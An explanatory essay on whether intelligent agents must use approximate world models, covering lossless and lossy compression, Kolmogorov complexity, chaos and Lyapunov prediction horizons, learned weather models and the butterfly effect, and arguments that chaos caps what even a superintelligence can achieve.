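# Does Intelligence Require Approximation? Chaos, Limited Resources, and Lossy and Lossless Compression

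## What do exact, approximate, lossless and lossy mean for a model of the world?

An intelligent agent, whether an animal, a person or a computer program, predicts what its surroundings will do and acts on the predictions. Its world model is whatever in the agent lets it make these predictions, including predictions about the effects of its own actions. A chess player's sense of how an opponent will reply is part of a world model, and so are the equations in a weather forecaster's computer. An exact model gives the true next state of the world or, where the outcome is random, the true probability of each outcome. An approximate model gives predictions or probabilities that differ from the true ones.

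Most world models in daily use are approximate, and people disagree about why. One explanation is chaos. A chaotic system such as the weather is deterministic, meaning that its present state fixes its future, but small differences in the starting state grow exponentially (at an average rate called the Lyapunov exponent), so even a tiny error in measuring the present eventually ruins the forecast. On this view, an agent approximates because parts of its world are unpredictable, and it could stop if the world were predictable. The rival explanation is that every real agent is bounded, with limited memory, computing time and measurements, and may need approximate models even of a predictable world.

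### Two claims in one

The view that only unpredictable situations force approximate modelling combines the claim that unpredictability forces approximation with the claim that nothing else does. Either claim could be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

Unpredictability does not necessarily force approximation. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, yet a model that gives heads a probability of one half is exact by the definition above. A world with simple, known rules can also force approximation if the rules take too long to follow. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate the grid exactly. An observer with a limited budget would instead learn which kinds of moving object tend to form on the grid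 and how they behave.

Whether something is unpredictable can depend on who is trying to predict it. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits. The string is fully determined, but an observer without the key and with a realistic amount of computing time cannot tell a good generator's output from pure chance. Finzi and colleagues conclude that randomness is relative to the observer. But if "unpredictable" just means "this agent cannot predict it", then every agent that runs out of computing time faces an unpredictable situation, and the claim that only unpredictability forces approximation becomes true by definition.

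The claim is testable only if predictability depends on the world and the available measurements, not on the agent's computer. A workable standard is that a situation is predictable if an agent with the same measurements but unlimited memory and time could forecast it exactly. By this standard, the Game of Life on a visible grid is predictable. Somewhat oddly, the generator is also predictable once enough of its output has appeared, because an agent with unlimited computing power could search every possible key. A chaotic system is not predictable if the agent can measure it only roughly.

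### Four things people call approximate

"Approximate" is just as ambiguous. Suppose a commuter at a bus stop has a phone app that tracks the next bus and estimates when it will arrive.

The app may know the position of the bus only to the nearest hundred metres. This imprecise measurement is an input to the model, and the calculation that turns it into an arrival time could still be flawless.

The app may also give a probability instead of a single arrival time, say a 70% chance that the bus comes within five minutes. If the arrival is a matter of chance and the true chance is 70%, this answer contains no error, although people often call such answers approximate because they don't commit to one time. A model that named a definite minute would be worse. The case is harder if the arrival time already follows from facts that the app cannot measure. The probability then describes the app's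 ignorance, and a large part of the argument about chaos is over whether such a probability can still count as exact.

The app also ignores many details, such as the colour of the bus and the names of the passengers. A model that leaves out details is a coarse model, but it can still be exact about what it keeps. Leaving out the colour does no harm, because the colour has no effect on when the bus arrives. Leaving out roadworks can make the predicted arrival time wrong, because roadworks can delay the bus.

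Finally, the app's predictions can be wrong. It might predict 8:10 when the bus comes at 8:14, or repeatedly give a 70% chance on mornings when the true chance is 50%. A probability is wrong only when it differs from the true one. Only wrong predictions make a model approximate in the strict sense. Imprecise measurements and missing details often lead to wrong predictions, but they don't have to.

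Much of the disagreement about intelligence and approximation comes from switching between these senses. The claim that every agent leaves out details is close to a truism, since no agent stores the whole world. An argument for it does not establish the much stronger claim that every agent must get its predictions wrong.

### Why a predictor is also a compressor

Information theory can use data compression to measure how wrong a model is. Lossless compression shortens data so that the original can be recovered exactly, while lossy compression allows only something close to the original to be recovered. As Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* explains, ZIP files and PNG images are lossless, while JPEG images and MP3 audio permanently discard some information to save more space.

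Suppose the bus company logs the 8:10 service each day, and that each morning has one of four outcomes with known probabilities. A clerk could write each outcome in two bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1), but the code below uses fewer bits on average.

| Outcome | Probability | Code word | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Late | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Very late | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Cancelled | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

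No code word is the beginning of another, so the string 0111100 can only be read as on time, cancelled, late, on time. Each outcome of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so halving the probability adds one bit. The lengths follow this rule because short code words are scarce. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, express this limit as the Kraft inequality. If the code words have lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, the sum of 2^(−l) over all of them cannot exceed 1. The word 0 uses half of that total and the word 10 uses a quarter. The average message is shortest when each outcome's share of the total equals its probability.

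The relation also works in reverse. Any code that uses the whole budget implies a probability of 2^(−l) for an outcome whose codeword is l bits long, so anyone who designs a compressor is making a forecast, even if they don't realize it. Real probabilities are seldom exact powers of one half, but arithmetic coding handles this by encoding a whole record at once. A record to which the model gives probability P then takes about log₂(1/P) bits, according to the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, which explains the rules and rationale of a prize for lossless text compression.

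Entropy, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), is the average number of bits needed per outcome when the probabilities are the true ones. For the bus log it is 1.75 bits a morning. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that no uniquely readable code can average fewer bits than the entropy and that the best code comes within one bit of it. When a long record is encoded as a whole, that gap is less than one bit for the entire record, so it hardly matters.

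Suppose the clerk's model is wrong. If he believes that all four outcomes are equally likely, he uses two-bit code words and therefore 2 bits a morning. If he has the table reversed, with code words of 3, 3, 2 and 1 bits, he uses 2.625 bits on average. The excess over 1.75 bits measures the error in his probabilities. It is never negative, because no set of beliefs gives a shorter average code than the true probabilities.

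Both logs are still lossless despite their inaccurate models, because anyone with the code book can recover every morning exactly. "Exact" and "approximate" describe a model, while "lossless" and "lossy" describe what happens to a record. An approximate model can therefore drive a lossless compressor, though the compressed record will be somewhat longer. The compressor fails if the model rules out something that then happens, because an outcome with probability zero has no code word. A clerk who is certain that the bus always runs on time needs no bits until the first late morning, which he has no way to record.

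The length of the model matters too. A model that contains the whole log gives it a probability of 1 and encodes it in zero bits, but the model is then as long as the log. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest therefore counts both the length of the model and the length of the data encoded with it, and its organisers argue that the model with the smallest total predicts best.

### Kolmogorov complexity

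Entropy is calculated from the probabilities of all the messages a source can produce, so it doesn't measure the complexity of any particular message. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is enormously complicated. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, applies to a single string. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then stops. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program in one language can translate programs written in another.

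The digits of π show the difference between looking random and being complex. A reader given the thousand digits that begin 14159 can shorten the list and predict the next digit only by recognising them. A short program can print as many digits of π as anyone wants, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the first n digits grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n. A string of n coin flips, by contrast, almost always has a complexity of about n, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. At most one string in 1,024 of any given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself.

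For a deterministic world, Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the world's history exactly. No algorithm can compute this length for every string. A search may keep finding shorter programs, but in general it cannot prove that the latest one is the shortest. The definition also doesn't account for running time, so the shortest program might take longer than the age of the universe to print its output, and an agent with a deadline may have no use for it.

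### What lossy compression saves

Lossless compression can shrink a record only so far, and a record whose entropy exceeds the available memory will not fit. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) describes the basic problem of communication as reproducing a message "either exactly or approximately". His rate-distortion theory shows how many bits approximation can save. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per symbol that lets a decoder rebuild a record with an average error of at most D.

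For flips of a fair coin, the natural measure of error is the share of flips that the decoder gets wrong. The function is then

R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) = D log₂(1/D) + (1 − D) log₂(1/(1 − D))

for any D between 0 and one half. Here h(D) is the entropy of a biased coin that lands heads with probability D.

To see why the formula holds, suppose a decoder has rebuilt the record with a share D of the flips wrong. To recover the original, it needs only a list of which flips to reverse. That list behaves like a run of tosses of the biased coin, so it takes at most h(D) bits per flip. The original contains one bit per flip, so the rebuilt version must already contain the rest, at least 1 − h(D) bits per flip. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the full derivation and explains that codes can approach this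 limit as the record grows longer, though short codes remain well short of it.

| Tolerated share of errors D | Bits per flip R(D) | Bits for 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 919 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At D = 0.11 the entropy h(D) is 0.4999, so tolerating 11% errors halves the bits. The obvious way to halve a record of 1,000 flips is to store every second flip and guess the others, which leaves about 250 errors. The ideal code also uses 500 bits but leaves only about 110 errors, spread across the whole record. In Shannon's scheme, the encoder and decoder share a list of reference sequences, and the encoder stores only the list position of a sequence close to the record. With 500 bits the list has 2⁵⁰⁰ entries, far too many for any computer to search one by one, so R(D) measures only the memory needed, not the computing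 time.

The first errors save the most. Accepting 1% of flips wrong cuts the record by 8%, and each further error buys less.

The errors come from having only 500 bits of memory for 1,000 bits of entropy, not from any difficulty in predicting these flips, which have already happened. This supports the rival answer, that limited agents approximate because they are limited. The support is weaker than it seems, though, because records of a predictable world compress well. An agent with very little memory can keep a million digits of π without loss if it has time to recompute them. A shortage of memory alone forces errors only when a record is too large to fit even after lossless compression.

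Lossy compression also doesn't always mean false beliefs. The theory lets the user choose the measure of error, and as Grünwald and Vitányi note, what counts as useful information depends on the situation. A manager who cares only about cancellations can reduce the bus log to a yes or a no for each morning, which takes about 0.54 bits per morning on average, compared with 1.75 for the full log. This record is coarse and lossy, since nobody can rebuild the original log from it, but every entry is correct, so it is exact about cancellations.

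### How strong is the thesis?

"Intelligence requires approximation" can be a thesis about the meaning of a word, about what physics allows, or about what works in practice.

Whether intelligence requires approximation by definition depends on the definition chosen, so experiments cannot settle it. Someone might define intelligence as getting by on a simplified picture of the world, so that a machine with a perfect copy would only be looking things up. But a widely used kind of definition does not support this requirement. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest informally describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That description does not mention approximation, and an agent with an exact model would hardly do worse by it.

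The physical version is that an exact intelligence is conceivable but nobody could build one. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives an example. The ball's motion is deterministic, but nobody can place the ball with better than atomic precision, and atomic precision allows centimetre-accurate predictions for fewer than 12 bounces. More intelligence or a better simulation does not help. This limit applies to every possible agent, though it is directly a limit on measurement. It rules out a single accurate forecast of the thirteenth bounce, but leaves open whether an agent could give correct probabilities for that bounce.

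The practical version of the claim is only that agents with realistic resources do better with approximate models than with exact ones. One example is the Game of Life observer who learns how moving objects usually behave. Cheaper computing could weaken this version for a particular task, but an unusual exception would not refute it.

The physical version is more open to counterexamples. A noughts and crosses program can hold the complete rules of its game, with every position and legal move, and predict without error how each move will change the board. It is a bounded agent with an exact model, and it runs on a cheap phone. A program confined to one small game may not be intelligent, but then the physical thesis depends on how wide a range of environments an agent has to handle before it counts as intelligent.

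## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and can do all the necessary calculations. For this intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past (quoted in Heninger and Johnson, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, 2023).

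No real agent can measure the present perfectly. In many systems, a slightly wrong measurement gives only a slightly wrong forecast. The mathematician Henri Poincaré found exceptions in the late 1880s, while studying how three bodies move under one another's gravity. In 1908 he explained more generally that a tiny difference in the starting state can produce an enormous difference later, making prediction impossible. This property is now called sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

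In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered by accident how much a small rounding error can grow in a weather simulation. To repeat part of an earlier run, he typed in numbers from its printout. His computer worked to six decimal places but the printout showed only three, so a value such as 0.506127 went in as 0.506. The new run followed the old one at first and then drifted away. Lorenz later recalled that the differences doubled about every four days of simulated weather, and that all resemblance had disappeared sometime in the second month.

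Heninger and Johnson use chaos to reply to Laplace. Even if exact knowledge of the present would give an exact forecast, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system gives an approximately correct forecast only for a while.

### The horizon formula

Suppose the error in the starting state is δ. In a chaotic system a small error grows on average by the same factor in each unit of time, so after a time t it is about δe^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error its user can tolerate. This happens at a time T for which

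δe^(λT) = Δ, and therefore T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

T is the prediction horizon. Lorenz's accident provides a check on the formula. An error that doubles every four days has λ = ln 2 / 4, or about 0.17 per day. The rounding error of 0.000127 must grow about 4,000 times to become as large as the rounded value. The formula predicts that this takes 48 days, which is in the second month, as observed.

Suppose Lorenz had typed in numbers a thousand times more precise. Dividing δ by 1,000 adds ln(1,000)/λ ≈ 6.9/λ to the horizon, or about 40 days in his simulation. Each further thousandfold improvement adds another 40 days, so each extra day of forecast requires a larger increase in precision than the last.

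More precise measurements extend a forecast much further in a system without chaos than in a chaotic one. If a dispatcher knows a train's speed to within 1 km/h, the error in its predicted position grows by at most a kilometre every hour. Measuring the speed a thousand times more precisely keeps the forecast accurate for a thousand times as long.

The formula gives an average. Errors grow faster from some states than from others, so the weather is easier to forecast on some days than on others. The growth is exponential only while the error is small, since an error can't exceed the range of states the system can reach. The formula also assumes that the forecaster has the right equations.

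### One binary digit per step

The doubling map is one of the simplest chaotic systems. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, written x → 2x mod 1. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that has crossed the point. So 0.10110… becomes 0.0110… after one step and 0.110… after two.

The first binary digit is 0 if the number is in the left half of the interval and 1 if it is in the right half. A forecaster who has measured the first 20 digits can name the correct half now and for the next 19 steps. At the twentieth step, the forecaster has no measured digits left and can only guess. Errors double at each step, so λ is ln 2 and the horizon formula becomes T = log₂(Δ/δ). A measurement about a thousand times more precise gives ten more binary digits, which extends the forecast by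 ten steps.

An ordinary computer can show the effect within a second. Starting from 0.3, the true path runs 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then repeats those four numbers forever. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the computer reaches exactly 0.5 at step 53 and 0 at step 54, and it stays there. Every doubling is exact, so the only error comes from storing 0.3, which has an endless binary expansion, in a limited number of digits. After 54 steps, none of those digits are left.

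A program that stores the fraction 3/10 instead can follow the path forever. The prediction horizon therefore doesn't apply to a starting state with a short exact description. But almost no numbers have such a description, and no measurement could show that a physical quantity was exactly 3/10.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The 12-bounce limit on predicting pinball comes from a similar calculation. Heninger (2023) reduces the game to three discs of radius R, arranged in a triangle with gaps of length L between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces.

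If two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they hit the same disc of radius R at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. If θ is the angle between the first ball's path and a line straight out from the surface, the angles for the two balls differ by d/(R cos θ). Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of 2d/(R cos θ) to each other. After crossing a gap of length L, they are at least 2L/(R cos θ) times as far apart as before. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this factor is at least 2L/R. With discs of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

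Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the diameter of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so if one ball hits a disc in the centre, the other misses it.

Most of Heninger's simplifications make the ball easier to predict than it would be on a real table. He assumes that its speed and direction are known exactly and that the discs are perfect circles. His assumption that nobody could place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, is more debatable. He supports it with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which a more precise position means a less certain velocity. But placing an 80-gram ball to within an atom's width only has to make its velocity uncertain by about 10⁻²³ metres per second, which is much too small to matter over a few bounces. Quantum mechanics alone would allow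 position errors closer to 10⁻¹⁷ m. A better reason to stop at 10⁻¹⁰ m is that the ball and discs are made of atoms, so their surfaces are rough and vibrate with heat.

The correction makes surprisingly little difference. Placing the ball ten million times more precisely adds only ten bounces, for a total of about 22.

### Why a chaotic path resists compression

Suppose an observer of the doubling map writes down 0 or 1 at each step, depending on which half of the interval from 0 to 1 the number is in. For a typical starting number, the record looks like a series of coin flips. Each step adds one bit, and no lossless code can make the record shorter on average.

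Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy extends this idea to other systems. An observer divides the possible states into cells and records which cell the system is in at each step. The entropy is the average number of bits each new entry adds for someone who already has all the earlier ones, using the choice of cells that makes this number highest. For the doubling map it is one bit per step. Smaller cells don't raise it. With four cells instead of two, the first entry reveals two binary digits, but every later entry repeats one known digit and adds one new one. For a clock pendulum the entropy is zero, because someone who has watched it for long enough learns almost nothing from the next swing.

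This rate is closely related to the Lyapunov exponent. A system with several variables has several exponents, positive in directions where nearby states move apart and negative where they come together. Pesin's formula, which Yakov Pesin proved in the 1970s, equates the entropy with the sum of the positive exponents. It holds for smooth systems whose long-run statistics meet certain conditions. For other smooth systems, the sum is still an upper limit on the entropy. Lorenz's 1963 three-equation model of convection has one positive exponent, about 0.906 per unit of model time. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to an entropy of about 1.3 bits per unit.

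Entropy describes averages, but a theorem Alexander Brudno published in 1983 applies to individual paths. For almost every starting state, the Kolmogorov complexity of the recorded path grows at the rate of the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy. No compressor can therefore shorten a sufficiently detailed record of Lorenz's model over a million units of time below about 1.3 million bits. The path from 3/10 under the doubling map is one of the rare exceptions to the theorem's rate.

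Although the rules of these systems fit on a single line, storing the rule and the starting state and then recomputing the path saves no space. To reproduce 1,000 steps of the doubling map, the starting state needs about 1,000 binary digits, so the program is as long as the record it was supposed to shorten. The digits of π, by contrast, can be recomputed by a short program. In a chaotic system, almost all the information is in the starting state, and the path reveals it gradually.

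Extra computing time therefore cannot make up for a shortage of memory here, although it can with π. A record of a typical chaotic path fills an agent's memory at a steady rate, however fast its computer is, and once the memory is full the agent has to discard something. This loss requires both chaos and limited memory, since an agent with unlimited memory could keep the whole record and a regular system would leave little to keep.

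The information available at the start also limits a forecast. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI weather prediction, expresses the predictability time as the information in the initial measurement divided by the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy. If the measurement gives 20 binary digits and one bit is lost per step, the forecast lasts 20 steps. In systems with several positive Lyapunov exponents, this time can differ somewhat from the one given by the horizon formula, which follows only the fastest-growing error.

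### The two-week limit on weather

Meteorologists usually put the limit of detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early simulation of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. If this steady doubling were the only constraint, the limit would only reflect the instruments of the time, and each halving of the starting error would extend it by five days.

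In 1969 Lorenz argued that there is a limit to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, which no instrument could overcome. Small movements in the atmosphere change faster than large ones. For example, a thunderstorm develops in hours, and a large pressure system over days. An error in the smallest eddies soon spoils the forecast of eddies twice their size, then of eddies twice as large again, until it reaches the scale of the whole planet. Observing even smaller eddies delays this only by the time the error takes to spread from them to the next larger ones, which is short because the smallest eddies change fastest.

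In the standard theory of turbulence, the time an eddy takes to change is proportional to its size raised to the power 2/3. Each halving of the smallest observed scale then adds only 63% as much time as the halving before it. If, for illustration, the final step to the largest scale takes five days, the total can never exceed

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

| Times the smallest observed scale is halved | Horizon with ever-quicker steps (days) | Horizon if every step took five days |
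|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 15 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 20 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 25 |
| 10 | 13.4 | 55 |
| Without end | 13.5 | No limit |

The right-hand column behaves like the horizon formula, in which better measurement always extends the forecast. In the middle column, the first two halvings add about five days and the rest combined add less than three and a half. Many researchers now reserve the name "butterfly effect" for the stronger claim that even a vanishingly small error ruins the forecast after a fixed time. Whether this holds for the real atmosphere depends on how fast errors spread from small scales to large ones.

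Lorenz's own figure is open to criticism. Vonich and Hakim cite work by Shen and colleagues showing that his 1969 model left out the process that feeds large storms in the middle latitudes and the friction-like processes that drain energy, as Lorenz later conceded. Simulations that include these processes still show a limit to prediction, but it comes slightly later. In some, errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

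Modern simulations also show how errors spread from small weather patterns to large ones. Selz and Craig report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that tiny errors first grow where there are thunderstorms and heavy rain, and make the predicted pattern of clouds useless within 6 to 12 hours. Waves in the air carry the errors outwards, and they reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

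Today's forecasts are not yet good enough for this to matter much. Selz and Craig report an estimate that the small-scale route becomes the main source of error only once starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, larger errors already in the starting state cause most of the forecast error. Better measurements can therefore still extend how far ahead we can forecast in practice, even if Lorenz was right about the ultimate limit.

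### Learned weather models without butterflies

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have forecast up to ten days ahead at least as well as the best physics-based models, with far less computation. Most learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of weather from observations. They were not given the laws of physics, which raises the question of whether they learned the butterfly effect from the data.

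Learned weather models apparently did not reproduce the butterfly effect when tested. Selz and Craig (2023) ran the first test in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* and found that tiny differences between starting states grew only slowly in Pangu-Weather, a network developed by Huawei. In 2026 they tested six learned models, using differences a thousand times smaller than the usual uncertainty in a starting state, and compared the results with those of a physics-based model detailed enough to simulate individual storms. Some of the learned models showed no fast early growth. Others did, but only because of numerical noise, and in some cases the result changed when the same model ran on a different kind of processor.

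*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that each produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM-ENS, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, where small-scale differences between forecasts started far too small and did not grow. In the other three models, these differences were already close to full size at the first step, so they had little room to grow quickly and the test is less informative. Both 2026 studies used forecasts from a single date, 26 June 2021.

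A model can evidently forecast the weather well but misrepresent how quickly its forecasts should become inaccurate. Someone who used Pangu-Weather alone to estimate how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted might conclude that there is no limit.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that both the skill and the failure arise because the training data leave out small, fast movements. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design on different versions of its history. The networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. A network trained on the full history reproduced the fast growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow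 variables were about seven times worse.

A network does worse with complete data, apparently because every learned model makes small errors, and a network that represents the fast variables amplifies its errors at the speed of those variables. A coarse network learns only their average effect on the slow variables. In the coarse network, the Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about eight times smaller than in the true system. The coarse network is therefore better than an imperfect detailed one, but not better than the true equations, which would give a perfect forecast from a perfect start.

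Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0, but errors in the 1-hour version grew more like those in a physics-based model. This comparison is harder to interpret because a nine-day forecast takes 9 steps in the 24-hour version and 216 in the 1-hour version, so the errors of individual steps have many more chances to add up.

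They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. A network trained on ERA5 predicted the past with skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. Laplace's intelligence would find both equally easy, but a physical simulation of the atmosphere should fail almost at once when run backwards, because friction and mixing erase small details and small errors grow explosively in reverse. The network can run backwards because its training data left out most of those details.

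### A month of weather, fitted in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim make the boldest recent claim about how far ahead the weather can be predicted. They used GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, and searched for starting states that would keep its forecasts accurate for as long as possible. They ran a forecast from the ERA5 starting state, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would have altered the error. Then they adjusted the numbers to reduce the error and repeated the process many times, gradually lengthening the period over which the forecast had to match the weather.

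For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In another set of 61 forecasts, fitted over 32 days, useful skill lasted for 27.5 days and statistically detectable skill for 33 days.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather being predicted. Vonich and Hakim claim that good starting states exist. They argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting state should give a good forecast for a month.

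The doubling map gives a reason for caution, because any sequence of left and right halves, however random, has a starting number that produces it. Anyone can find that number afterwards by writing the sequence as binary digits, but this doesn't help predict the next sequence. GraphCast is harder to fit in this way, since its starting state consists of only two snapshots of the atmosphere and has to reproduce 128. In effect, the adjusted starting state is a lossy code for a month of weather, about 1.6% as long as the original, and GraphCast is the decoder. It is remarkable that such a short code works, but finding it takes data from the whole month, which no forecaster has on the first day.

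Numerical precision also limited the fitting, as the horizon formula implies. With 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits, extending the fit beyond 14 days brought little benefit. Longer fits needed 64-bit numbers because they depended on increasingly small adjustments to the starting state.

The other difficulty is that a changed starting state can cancel out the model's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. Good hindsight forecasts alone therefore don't show that the adjusted starting states were closer to the truth.

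Part of the correction probably does fix errors in the starting state, though. In another experiment, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' average improvements then shrank from 64% to 10%, which suggests that much of the remaining correction fixed the starting state rather than compensating for one model's mistakes.

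The two-week limit is still disputed. GraphCast lacks the butterfly effect, so its long forecasts cannot show directly that the real atmosphere lacks it too. Vonich and Hakim answer that small-scale errors in the real atmosphere may affect the large scales only weakly. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* offers the more modest interpretation that two weeks is the limit for predicting the complete state of the atmosphere, while some slowly changing large-scale patterns have a lower entropy rate and can be predicted further ahead. Neither interpretation gives forecasters a way to find the right starting state in advance, so the practical limit has not changed.

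### Better forecasts inside the horizon

Most improvements in forecasting come from making better use of the time the horizon allows. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a learned model whose three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, which can give an extra day of warning. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект навчився передбачати траєкторію ураганів на добу раніше* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the model's average error in a storm's position five days ahead at about 230 km, compared with 370 km for the main European system of physics-based forecasts. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that by early September the model's storm tracks for the 2026 season were more accurate than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane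 Center in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

An extra day matters a great deal to a town that has to evacuate, but it doesn't contradict any estimate of the prediction horizon, because five days is well within two weeks. Older models lost accuracy through their own errors as well as through chaos, and a better model can recover the accuracy lost to those errors.

A conventional forecaster learns from a long record of the system it will predict. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) tested whether large pretrained models could forecast a system they had never seen from only a stretch of its recent behaviour. Across 10,000 different paths, they were competitive at short-term forecasting and at reproducing a system's long-run statistics. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a model entirely on 20,000 artificial chaotic systems, which they found with an evolutionary search.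 The model could also forecast unfamiliar systems, including some measured in real experiments.

These pretrained models reduce the amount of data a forecaster needs to learn how a system behaves, so forecasts can approach the prediction horizon sooner. They cannot extend the horizon, because the system's Lyapunov exponent and the precision of the last measurement set it, and the models change neither.

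Forecasts for two to six weeks ahead can look like an exception. In October 2026, researchers at MIT and elsewhere published a method called Probabilistic Bias Correction, which learns the systematic errors of existing forecasting models and removes them. It doubled a leading model's accuracy at this range, according to the MIT announcement that Sinclair (2026) reproduces in *MIT Extends Weather Forecasting Window*. Paul (2026), in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, presents the result as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory.

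That goes too far. Forecasts at this range usually give probabilities for conditions averaged over a week or more, such as the chance of an unusually cold week. They depend partly on slow influences such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. An average changes more slowly than the daily weather, so it can stay predictable long after the daily details have become unpredictable.

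## Does chaos limit what an intelligent agent can achieve?

Chaos limits what an agent can achieve only when success depends on a forecast that chaos rules out. Few agents want a forecast for its own sake. A farmer who asks about next summer's weather wants a good harvest, and might get one without the forecast by planting a crop that tolerates both rain and drought. The argument that chaos limits agents often enough to matter is roughly as follows.

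1. To do well in the real world, an agent has to predict what will happen.
2. Much of the real world is chaotic.
3. No agent can measure a chaotic system precisely enough to predict it exactly for long.
4. So no agent can predict the real world exactly, and this limits how well even the most intelligent agent can do.

The third premise is sound for systems such as the weather. The others are more doubtful, and so is the size of the limit.

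### A ceiling for every intelligence

Heninger and Johnson defend a careful version of the argument. They imagine a superintelligence with as much memory and computing power as it wants, but bound by the laws of physics. Any limit on this agent also applies to people and to every real machine.

Even this agent is somewhat uncertain about the present, and chaos amplifies that uncertainty until its forecasts fail. Without better predictions to plan with, extra intelligence becomes much less useful. They conclude that some tasks have a low limit on performance that no agent can exceed.

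AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates this with three games. People already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, so a machine cannot do much better. Chess left a lot of room for improvement on human play, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. In pinball, no person or machine can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times on the way back.

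Intelligence can still be useful in a chaotic world, and Heninger and Johnson don't claim otherwise. A better forecaster can do better within the prediction horizon, and in simple chaotic systems the long-run statistics remain predictable. In harder cases, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

AI Impacts' most consequential example, the human brain, is also its most speculative. Single neurons and small neural networks behave chaotically in some conditions and not in others. AI Impacts puts the Lyapunov time, in which a small difference grows about 2.7-fold, at under a second, and infers that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second. That inference is too hasty, because by the horizon formula a copy accurate to one part in a million would last about 14 Lyapunov times. That could be several seconds,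 though still far less than the length of a conversation.

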